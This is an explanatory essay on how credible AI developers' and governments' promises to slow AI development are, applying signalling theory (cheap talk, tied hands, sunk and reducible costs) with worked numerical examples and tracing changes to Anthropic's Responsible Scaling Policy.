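# Costly signals and binding commitments for slowing AI development: how they work and when they are credible

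## Why a promise to slow down is hard to believe

A commitment to slow AI development is a promise by a company or a government to train, use or release advanced AI systems later, or at a lower rate, than it otherwise could. Most people who ask for such promises argue that making AI systems safe takes time, and that the next generation of systems may arrive before that work is done. In September 2026, within a nine-hour period, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Such statements are easy to make, but it is harder to judge how far to rely on them, and this would be true even if every executive involved were honest.

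Most of the promises come from a few frontier developers, companies whose AI models are at or near the most capable in existence. Dario Amodei's Anthropic makes Claude, Sam Altman's OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (xAI in older documents) also train their own models. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, compete with all of these.

Several developers have put their promises into safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks. These are usually built from if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a specified capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, then specified safeguards must be in place or work must stop. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats this kind of policy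 as a template for restraint in general, because it applies again at each new level of capability and sets out how a developer may earn the right to continue. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause.

### What a developer can slow

A company can delay one stage of a frontier model's development while the others continue. The first stage is training, which begins with a long and expensive phase called pretraining. The company's own staff then use the model, increasingly to do the research that leads to the next one. The company releases the model to customers after that, sometimes months later. The rate of progress is measured across models, as the speed at which capabilities rise from one generation to the next.

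A pause halts training or deployment, and a delay moves a date. Pacing limits the rate of progress without halting it, and this is what most company leaders now say they want. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Altman was less specific, writing in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody will ever observe how fast progress otherwise could have been, so pacing is easier to claim and harder to check than a pause or a delay.

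The length of a delay is also a poor guide to how much it slows AI development. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes two steps that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. It would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. And for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay, with research continuing meanwhile, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar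 work by about four. These figures come from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. He also favours a pause, so he has a stake in finding that smaller measures do little. Still, the ordering makes sense, because a company can keep improving its methods while it postpones a training run, but it gives up some of that research if it can't use its best model.

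Advocates of slowing AI development disagree about how to do it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a mandatory temporary pause that covers both internal and released models, partly because a simple rule is easier to enforce. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues against six-month pauses in training runs and in favour of capping the computing power that companies use for their own research. So when a company promises to "slow down", people first need to know which activity it will slow, and relative to what schedule.

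### The information problem

Suppose there are two kinds of AI developer. A cautious one would accept real losses to avoid a disaster, and a racing one would not. Outsiders have only a developer's statements to judge which kind it is, and both kinds have good reasons to promise to slow down.

A developer that intends to keep racing can still benefit from promising to slow down, partly because the promise may help it recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He presents this as a way for good conduct to spread, and it may well be one, but competition for staff also rewards a reputation for caution whether or not the company deserves it. A racing developer would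 also like regulators to think new rules are unnecessary, and would especially like a rival to believe its promise and slow down.

A promise to slow down tells the listener almost nothing about the developer making it if a racing developer would make it as readily as a cautious one. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Cheap talk can inform when speaker and listener want the same outcome, as when two people on the phone agree where to meet, but it is unreliable when the speaker would gain from misleading the listener. Amodei's November essay includes an example. He rejects stopping AI development because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may mean it, but outsiders could not observe the change of belief that would trigger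 the promise, so they could never catch Anthropic breaking it.

A company's actions can be nearly as hard for outsiders to interpret as its statements. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the six-week delay had happened. Nobody outside had seen the original November date, and nobody outside will see when pretraining starts. But it also gives a reason to believe in the delay. In a prospectus filed in October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic did move something. The same claim in a blog post would have been much less credible, because Anthropic would have had much less to lose if it was untrue.

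Developers also lack this information about one another. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. If OpenAI cannot tell what its rivals are doing, despite its expertise and its contacts across a small industry, the public has little chance of finding out.

### The incentive problem

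Even if everyone could see that a developer meant what it said, its promise to slow down could still fail.

A company can sincerely promise to slow down and later have reason to break its word, as an example with invented figures shows. In January the company promises to hold back any model that fails a safety test until it has fixed the fault. It expects the wait to cost $1 billion in lost sales and values the harm avoided at $2 billion, so it intends to keep the promise. In September a model fails the test in the same week that a rival launches a comparable product, and the wait will now cost $4 billion. The company cares about safety as much as it did in January, but it is now $2 billion better off if it breaks the promise. Even someone who knew the company's intentions in January could not have relied on them to predict what it would do in September.

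Competition raises the price from one billion to four. A developer with a lead over its rivals can use that lead for safety work and still finish in front, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. If it is still going slowly when the lead runs out, it falls behind, and the developers still racing go on creating the danger that it slowed down to avoid. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of frontier companies, says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

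Concern about safety can give a company a reason to break even a sincere promise to stop. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it builds a technology that it considers dangerous: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. A company that accepts this argument can conclude in good faith that keeping its promise would make the world less safe, because a less careful company would overtake it.

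Carlsmith gives a numerical example in which two countries are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Suppose one country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If its rival is certain to rush, rushing too cuts the risk by ten percentage points, but if its rival will hold back, rushing raises the risk by forty. Carlsmith chose the figures for illustration, and he warns that a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger may rush whatever the other side does. But for a country that reasons this way, the right policy depends on what it expects its rival to do, so it matters a great deal whether the rival's promise is credible.

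The two problems need different solutions. A perfect lie detector would show whether a developer is sincere today, but it would do nothing about the developer's temptations next year. An unbreakable contract would bind a racing developer as firmly as a cautious one, so nobody would need to know which kind had signed it. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writers on international relations often confused commitment with signalling until James Fearon separated them in the 1990s.

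### The advantage of having fewer options

A commitment is credible when others can see that whoever made it will still want to keep it when the time comes. Good character may be enough among friends, but a competitor usually has to change its own incentives by making some of its future choices worse or removing them.

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) uses the purchase of a house to explain how someone can gain by limiting their own choices. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He can announce that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than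 it is worth to him, so he would walk away. Because $16,000 is now really his limit, the seller can either take it or look for another buyer.

Schelling's buyer commits himself to get a better price, whereas a developer that promises to slow down wants to reassure people, but the mechanism is the same. If the company in the invented example had stood to forfeit $3 billion for releasing the faulty model, it would have kept its promise in September, because breaking it would have cost $3 billion and keeping it a net $2 billion.

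Schelling says the bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer can't get out of it. He points out that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would leave the buyer as free as before. A forfeit therefore binds the buyer only if the person who collects it won't waive it. The buyer can also stake only his reputation. That can work, and is sometimes the only device available, but other people have to know both what he promised and what he then did. On that reasoning, a developer can stake its reputation far more convincingly on a product launch, which everyone sees, than on the start of a training run, which happens inside its own data centres.

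*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can get other states to believe them, which are tying their hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by making a commitment that will harm them only if they break it. In Fearon's account, that harm is an audience cost, meaning the punishment a promisor receives from people who heard the promise. A sunk cost is one the promisor incurs immediately, whatever it does later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies these terms to AI, treating a public commitment to test models as an attempt to tie hands and money spent on testing facilities as a sunk cost. How credible each kind of cost makes a promise depends on its size and on who would be willing to bear it.

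Some announcements neither bind anyone nor claim to. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented Anthropic's November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is candid, but because the company can end an experiment without breaking its word, rivals and the public have little to rely on beyond the first trial.

### Who makes the promise, and to whom

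Promises to slow down are made between three pairs of parties, and Amodei's September plan has a step for each. A company makes promises to the public and to its government. They can see little of what happens inside the company, but the government could compel it to give outsiders access. Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. A company also makes promises to its rivals, who understand the technology well but gain if the company really does slow down and they don't have to. Competition law also makes it harder for companies to coordinate, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

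When states make promises to each other, no legislature can impose the same limits on all of them, as one can on companies within a country. Carlsmith points this out, and he doubts that creating such a body would be wise, because it would concentrate so much power. The three relations also affect one another. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating a slowdown. An American company deciding whether to keep a promise to an American rival may be thinking about a Chinese rival.

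Judging how credible a particular promise is requires answering several questions. How large must a cost be before a racing developer refuses to bear it, and does it matter whether the cost comes before or after the promise? When developers have promised to stop, which clauses allow them to continue, and what have actual pauses cost the companies that took them? Do customers, employees, investors and voters punish a broken promise, and where they do not, can courts, auditors or a company's own charter provide the penalty? Can a promise that is conditional on rivals also slowing down ever take effect? Can a government bind its successors, or show another government that it is complying? If some of these devices work only under certain conditions, which commitments to slow down meet those conditions?

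## Four kinds of cost and what each can prove

Suppose a company promises to slow down and spends $500 million on a safety-testing centre the same day. A rival makes the same promise and spends nothing, but signs a contract under which it forfeits $500 million if it breaks its word. The first company has sunk a cost, and the rival has tied its hands. A year later, the first company would gain as much by breaking its promise as if it had never built the centre, while the rival would gain $500 million less because of the contract.

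Fearon studied this difference in threats between governments. In his game, a government that wants to deter a challenger chooses how large a signal to send. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to press its claim. If it does, the government has to fight or back down.

Fearon found that leaders in the game never bluff when each side responds as well as it can to the other. They don't send a costly signal, or stake their reputation on a threat, and then back down. Roughly, this is because challengers would learn to ignore any signal that irresolute leaders were willing to send, so resolute leaders would send a larger one. Resolute leaders lose nothing by tying their hands more tightly, since they don't expect to back down. A leader who stakes only a little therefore looks weak, as Yoder (2026) notes in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* when discussing Fearon's argument.

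Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tied hands make war more likely. Tying their hands gives honest leaders credibility without spending anything, but they can't easily retreat if the challenger misjudges the situation and presses on.

Fearon recognised that real governments sometimes bluff, and he left this as a puzzle. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers one explanation. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the odds of winning, so it both sinks a cost and ties hands. Bluffing becomes possible in a model where one act does both. Much of what an AI company can do also combines the two. A testing centre costs money, and it makes the company look worse if it later ignores what the centre finds. So Fearon's result does not guarantee that a company that has spent heavily on a promise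 means to keep it.

The theory also needs care when applied to AI because Fearon's leaders want to look willing to fight, whereas a developer that promises to slow down wants to look willing to hold back. Yoder calls the latter reassurance and argues that it is generally harder. He says a signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but needn't cost an honest one anything. A government ready to fight gives up nothing it wants when it commits itself to a threat, but even a peaceful government exposes itself to other enemies when it disarms to reassure a neighbour. A cautious developer is more like the government that disarms, because if it keeps its promise it may lose sales, and perhaps its lead, to companies that promised nothing.

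### Now or later, fixed or conditional

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) separated these two differences and identified two more kinds of cost. CSET's 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions* gives AI examples of all four and includes a case study of companies releasing language models.

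| | The sender pays whatever it does later | What the sender pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk cost: large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements for algorithms | Reducible cost: more interpretable AI models; alternative design principles; commitments to help develop investment standards |
| The sender pays later | Installment cost: sustained verification of AI systems; accounting tools for the AI chips in data centres | Tied hands: policy statements; votes in international bodies; public commitments to test models |

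Quek's example of an installment cost is a nuclear base that the United States maintains in an ally's territory. Building the base is a sunk cost, but guarding and staffing it costs money every year. He estimates that one base costs about $260 million a year to maintain, compared with $384 million in total to build the special weapons storage facilities. Some installment costs are hard to escape, for instance when dismantling a base would cost more than keeping it. Others continue only as long as the sender chooses to pay. An AI company that promises to fund outside inspectors for five years may cancel the contract in the second year, so others can rely on the later payments only if there is a penalty for cancelling.

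A reducible cost is one the sender pays in advance and can recover by doing what it said it would do. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters while threatening war. The shelters cost money now, but they reduce its losses if it carries out the threat. The equivalent for a promise to slow down is a deposit that the developer gets back if it does.

CSET's examples don't all fit this scheme well. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, but a sunk cost falls on the sender whether it backs down or not. Licensing requirements are also an odd example. The government that introduces them may incur a political cost, but companies bear much of the expense involuntarily, so their compliance is little evidence of their intentions. If interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand, were easier to repair and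 sell, a racing developer would recover some of its investment in them too. A reducible cost encourages a developer to keep its promise only if the developer has to keep it to recover the money.

Quek also tested whether the four kinds of cost persuade people. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. A high cost made the threat more credible for all four kinds. A low cost made it more credible only when X could recover the cost by carrying out the threat.

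This result is surprising because two of the conditions gave X identical incentives. According to the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, X would pay 2 with tied hands if it failed to carry out its threat. With the reducible cost, X had already paid 2 and would get 2 back if it carried out the threat. In both conditions, X lost 2 by backing down and nothing by following through. Participants may have doubted that anyone would collect a penalty later, or they may have given more weight to money already spent. Either explanation would favour deposits over threatened fines. But these participants were members of the public judging an imaginary threat of war, and a regulator or a rival company might judge a promise of restraint differently.

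### A promise in numbers

Suppose a developer gains *b* if others believe its promise to slow down, perhaps because regulators leave it alone or good researchers join it. It gains *V* by doing what the promise forbids, such as releasing a model early. If it makes the promise and then breaks it, it loses *a*, the penalty. All three could be in billions of dollars. *V* is 2 for a cautious developer, which gains little from racing because it dislikes the danger, and 10 for a racing one.

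A developer that makes no promise is free to race, so it gets *V*. One that keeps a promise gets *b*. One that breaks a promise gets *b* + *V* − *a*, assuming for now that everyone sees the breach and that the developer has already collected *b*.

| *b* and *a* | Developer | No promise | Promise and keep | Promise and break | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 3, *a* = 5 | Cautious | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 − 5 = 0 | Promise and keep |
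| *b* = 3, *a* = 5 | Racing | 10 | 3 | 3 + 10 − 5 = 8 | No promise |
| *b* = 6, *a* = 5 | Cautious | 2 | 6 | 6 + 2 − 5 = 3 | Promise and keep |
| *b* = 6, *a* = 5 | Racing | 10 | 6 | 6 + 10 − 5 = 11 | Promise and break |
| *b* = 11, *a* = 12 | Cautious | 2 | 11 | 11 + 2 − 12 = 1 | Promise and keep |
| *b* = 11, *a* = 12 | Racing | 10 | 11 | 11 + 10 − 12 = 9 | Promise and keep |

A developer that makes a promise must either give up *V* or pay the penalty *a*, and it will choose whichever is smaller. With a penalty of 5, a promise therefore costs the cautious developer 2 and the racing developer 5. If being believed is worth 3, only the cautious developer gains by promising, so the promise reveals which kind of developer made it. This works even though the penalty is too small to stop the racing developer from breaking a promise.

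If being believed is worth 6, the same penalty no longer deters the racing developer from making a promise it will break. It gains 6 from being believed and loses 5 to the penalty, for a net gain of 1. The only change is that a reputation for caution has become more valuable. Public concern about AI could have this effect by increasing the reward for sounding careful.

With a penalty of 12, both developers would lose by breaking their promise, so both keep it. Observers can't tell from the promise which developer is which, but they don't need to know this to rely on it. To bind a developer in this way, *a* has to be greater than *V*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives essentially the same condition in a model of promises between states.

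The case where *b* is 6 and *a* is 5 can't quite last, because people would notice that many promises were false. Suppose half of all developers are cautious, and the gain from a promise falls in proportion to people's trust in it. If every racing developer promised, half the promises would be false and a promise would be worth only 3, so racing developers would no longer gain by lying. If none of them promised, a promise would be worth 6 and they would gain by lying again. Lying settles at the level where one racing developer in five lies. Five promises in six are then honest, and a promise is worth 5, exactly the cost of breaking it. People would be right to trust most promises but would still sometimes be deceived.

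A cautious developer can avoid this suspicion if it can choose its own penalty. With *b* at 6, it could offer to forfeit 7. A racing developer that copied the offer and broke its word would get 6 + 10 − 7 = 9, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. The cautious developer still gets 6, because it never pays the forfeit. This is the reasoning behind Fearon's result on bluffing, and it makes it reasonable to ask a company that offers a small forfeit why it won't offer a larger one.

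The company may have a good reason to keep the forfeit small. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a court or arbitrator will wrongly find an honest company in breach. A forfeit of 7 then costs it 0.7 on average, which it can easily afford. A forfeit of 50 costs it 5 on average and leaves it with 1, so it would do better to make no promise and take 2. The less reliable the process for judging breaches, the smaller the penalty an honest company can safely accept.

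### The chance of getting caught

A developer that breaks a promise in secret may face no penalty. If *q* is the chance of detection, the expected penalty is *q* times *a*, and this product has to exceed *V*.

With *b* at 11 and *a* at 12, the racing developer keeps its promise only if *q* is above 10/12, or about 83%. If *q* is 50%, the expected penalty is 6. The racing developer then breaks its promise, because it gets 11 + 10 − 6 = 15 by breaking it and 11 by keeping it. The cautious developer still keeps its promise, because it would get only 11 + 2 − 6 = 7 by breaking it. If *q* falls to 10%, the expected penalty is 1.2, and even the cautious developer does better by breaking its promise, getting 11.8 instead of 11.

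A larger penalty can make up for weak detection. To bind the racing developer, *a* has to exceed 20 if *q* is 50%, and 100 if *q* is 10%. But if *q* is low enough, the required penalty is more than the company owns, or more than anyone would enforce. For Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic changes its mind about whether it can build AI safely, *q* is close to zero, so no realistic penalty could make it binding.

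Someone also has to impose the penalty once the breach is known. If there is an 80% chance that outsiders detect a breach and a 50% chance that they then act on it, the developer faces a 40% chance of being penalized. The expected penalty is then only 4.8 for a penalty of 12, which would restrain the cautious developer but not the racing one. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of those chances, so a developer that underestimates the monitoring system may breach the commitment and be caught.

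A deposit can make enforcement easier, because someone else already holds the money. Suppose the developer hands over 12 and gets it back only if it proves that it kept its promise. If a cheat could never produce the proof, a breach would always cost 12, even if nobody discovered exactly what had happened. But honest developers may also struggle to prove that they did not secretly train a model. If they fail one time in ten, they lose 1.2 on average, so keeping the promise is worth 11 − 1.2 = 9.8. The cautious developer still gains by promising, since its alternative is 2, but the racing developer now prefers to make no promise and take 10. Both developers would have made and kept the promise if honest developers could always prove compliance, but now only the cautious one does. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the public wants to identify the racing developer or restrain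 it.

The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* varies the share of the cost that a sender can recover. If proof is no problem but a developer that keeps its word recovers only half of the 12, it gets 11 − 6 = 5. That is enough for the cautious developer to make the promise. The racing developer would get 5 by keeping its word or 9 by breaking it, so it makes no promise and gets 10. A partial refund therefore also separates the two, but the cautious developer loses the 6 it can't recover.

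### When the temptation grows

So far *V* has stayed the same after the promise, but it can change. Suppose the racing developer makes its promise when *V* is 10, *b* is 11 and *a* is 12, and detection is certain. It intends to keep the promise, because keeping it brings 11 and breaking it brings 9. Its next model then turns out to be far more valuable than expected, and *V* rises to 20. Breaking the promise now brings 11 + 20 − 12 = 19, while keeping it still brings 11, so the penalty is no longer enough to deter the developer from breaking it.

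A cautious developer would face the same choice if its *V* rose from 2 to 20. It would help somewhat if the benefits of being believed arrived gradually and stopped after a breach. But even if half of *b* had yet to arrive, the developer would lose 12 + 5.5 = 17.5 by breaking the promise, which is still less than 20.

Patell and Guest discuss two ways this can happen to a government that promises not to use powerful AI against its rivals. In what they call a power shift, new capabilities make breaking the promise much more rewarding, or make an old penalty seem trivial. In a type shift, different people take charge or the same people come to want something different. Either can also happen to a company. If a new chief executive raises *V* from 2 to 10, a penalty of 5 that bound the previous management won't bind the new one.

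Yoder finds a related problem with rising states. A weak state may cooperate because it fears what stronger states would do if it didn't, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong. The same problem arises with a developer that depends on investors or regulators today but expects to need them less later.

One answer is to make the penalty grow with the gain from breaking the promise. A developer that forfeits 120% of that gain loses 12 when *V* is 10 and 24 when *V* is 20, so it always does better to keep its word. Nobody could measure the gain exactly, but a penalty set as a share of revenue or of the company's value would remain a better deterrent than a fixed sum as *V* rises. Another answer is to make shorter promises and renew them before *V* rises very far. But each renewal gives the developer a chance to leave, and it will be most tempted to do so when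 the promise is most important.

### What money spent in advance can show

A sunk cost does nothing to stop a developer from breaking its promise, so it can only provide evidence that the developer would keep its word anyway. Suppose a sincere developer gains nothing by racing, so its *V* is 0, while an insincere one has a *V* of 10, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. A developer that wants to be believed must first spend *s* on something visible, such as a testing centre.

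The sincere developer gets 0 if it stays silent and *b* − *s* if it spends the money and promises. The insincere developer gets 10 if it stays silent and *b* + 10 − *s* if it spends the money, promises and then races. Because it gets the 10 from racing either way, that gain doesn't affect its decision, and both developers spend the money whenever *b* is greater than *s*. If *b* is 6 for both, both will spend 5 and neither will spend 7, and there is no amount that only the sincere developer would spend.

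The result changes if one developer values being believed more than the other does. Suppose being believed is worth 8 to the sincere developer and 4 to the insincere one, and the testing centre costs 6. The sincere developer gains 2 by building it. The insincere one would end up with 4 + 10 − 6 = 8, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't build. If the values are swapped, only the insincere developer builds. So a sunk cost that is the same for both identifies the sincere developer only if that developer values being believed more.

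Patell and Guest think the condition fails for states that might gain overwhelming power through AI. An aggressive state gains more from calming its rivals because it can then dominate them, so it will pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would. They reach the same conclusion about installment costs that fall due whatever the state does. They suggest that money spent in advance could make a later breach more embarrassing if voters dislike the waste, but in that case the expected embarrassment restrains the state, rather than the spending itself.

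Whether a company's spending is evidence of sincerity probably depends on the audience. A racing developer may care more than a cautious one about persuading regulators to stay away, because new rules would constrain it more. If so, money spent to impress regulators is poor evidence of sincerity. But safety researchers may be more useful to a company that intends to follow their advice, so a cautious company may be willing to spend more to attract them.

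A cost can also separate sincere developers from insincere ones if it is lower for the sincere. Quek mentions the economist Michael Spence's idea of a signal whose cost varies with the quality of what the sender is selling. Letting outside inspectors in might cost a careful company 3 units in inconvenience and a careless one 8, because of what the inspectors would find. If being believed is worth 6 units to both, only the careful company lets them in. So access that might expose wrongdoing is better evidence of sincerity than an equally expensive building.

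### Evidence from outside the promise

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that this way of thinking pays too much attention to explicit commitments. Her signals include anything observable about a company that others can learn from, even things it never meant to communicate. People who ask only how to make commitments credible assume that every company wants the benefits of promising without having to follow through, and they design rewards to prevent that. She suggests it may be more useful to ask how to tell whether a company is trustworthy without relying on its commitments.

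She also gives practical reasons. The people who want a commitment may not have the power to demand one, and AI development is so complicated that they may not be able to tell whether a company has kept it. A statement of principles can honestly describe what its writers intend and still be useless for predicting the company's behaviour. Rosenstock favours the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, in which a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to do what that person expects.

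This objection is strong, because a promise covers only the situations its authors thought of, and a company makes many decisions that no promise covers. It may publish an embarrassing test result that it could have kept quiet, or move its best engineers from safety work to a product launch. In the worked example, everyone knows that *V* is 2 for one developer and 10 for the other, but in reality outsiders have to estimate *V*, and these decisions are some of the best evidence they have.

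But its value depends on how often a racing developer would behave the same way. Suppose a company is equally likely to be cautious or racing, and it publishes an embarrassing result. If 80% of cautious developers and 40% of racing ones would do that, the chance that the company is cautious rises from 50% to 67%. If investors and regulators then start rewarding such publications, and the share of racing developers that would publish them rises to 75%, the same act raises the chance only to about 52%.

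Rosenstock acknowledges this, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. She also compares signals by how easily others can fake them. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle can't easily do the same. Harmless frogs, however, can and do copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. She and O'Connor found that making a signal costly and making it hard to fake can serve the same purpose. Conduct, like a promise, is therefore informative only if a racing developer would find it harder to produce than one that isn't racing.

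Conduct can be harder to interpret than a promise because, as Yoder points out, an observer often can't tell which goal lies behind a state's friendly act. A company that releases a model late may have been worried about safety or short of chips. When a company makes a promise, it at least states what it is supposed to do and why.

Evidence of trustworthiness also offers limited protection if the temptation grows. A company that fits Jones's description, and gives real weight to the people relying on it, behaves as though it faces a penalty of its own for letting them down. But outsiders can't measure that penalty, and Rosenstock accepts that nobody can detect intentions. A good record might justify relying on a modest penalty while *V* is 2. Relying on the record alone would be much riskier if *V* could reach 20, because nobody has yet seen how the company behaves when it has that much to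 gain.

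## Company promises to stop, and the clauses that release them

A company can guard against the later temptation to continue by promising, while stopping still looks easy, that it will stop if a specified event occurs. Anthropic published the first safety framework built on such if-then commitments in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI.

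The company names a dangerous level of capability as a threshold and promises to test each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company promises to stop training or releasing it until the required safeguards are ready. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, with a biological or chemical weapon. The safeguards for this threshold include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

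Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter measures at each higher level. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its staff built better classifiers because they had to meet the ASL-3 standard before they could release certain models. The company put ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. The threat of a halt makes safeguards urgent even if the halt never comes. But the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the test, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

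### From an emergency exception to an escape clause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's example, in which a bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence. A rival with a better product and weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

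Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October 2024, opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that sentence. A footnote in version 2 contained a much broader exception than before, which let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Because of this footnote, Williams and Freund regard all the commitments in version 2 as conditional in principle.

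If any one rival can trigger an exception to a company's promise, the exception is likely to be available when the company wants it. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each independently has a 30% chance of passing a threshold in a given year without equivalent safeguards. The chance that none does is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the company has about a 76% chance of being released from its promise that year. The chance of release depends on the number of frontier developers as well as on how careful each one is.

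### The unfinished ladder

Anthropic also changed its tests and safeguards, according to the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In version 2 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had come to think that the level of ability it first chose did not justify them. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It also replaced fixed tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This change arguably made the policy stricter, since a company that has to show a model is safe can't rely on the absence of proof that it is dangerous.

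In 2025 critics complained that Anthropic had cancelled a promise about ASL-4 just before it fell due. Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It had promised to have the tests for each level ready by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May.

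Anthropic's reason was plausible, because a model might become dangerous at biology long before it could do AI research alone. Without the promise, though, a company can wait to write down what ASL-4 requires until it knows what it is able to build, and until then nobody can show that it has failed to comply. Something similar happened with ASL-3. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around its safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic changed the standard in the same month that it had to meet it.

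### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the language about not training or deploying without adequate safeguards. It divided the company's old commitments into measures that Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

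The main reason was competition. Anthropic repeated its argument that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will be left at the frontier, and added that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

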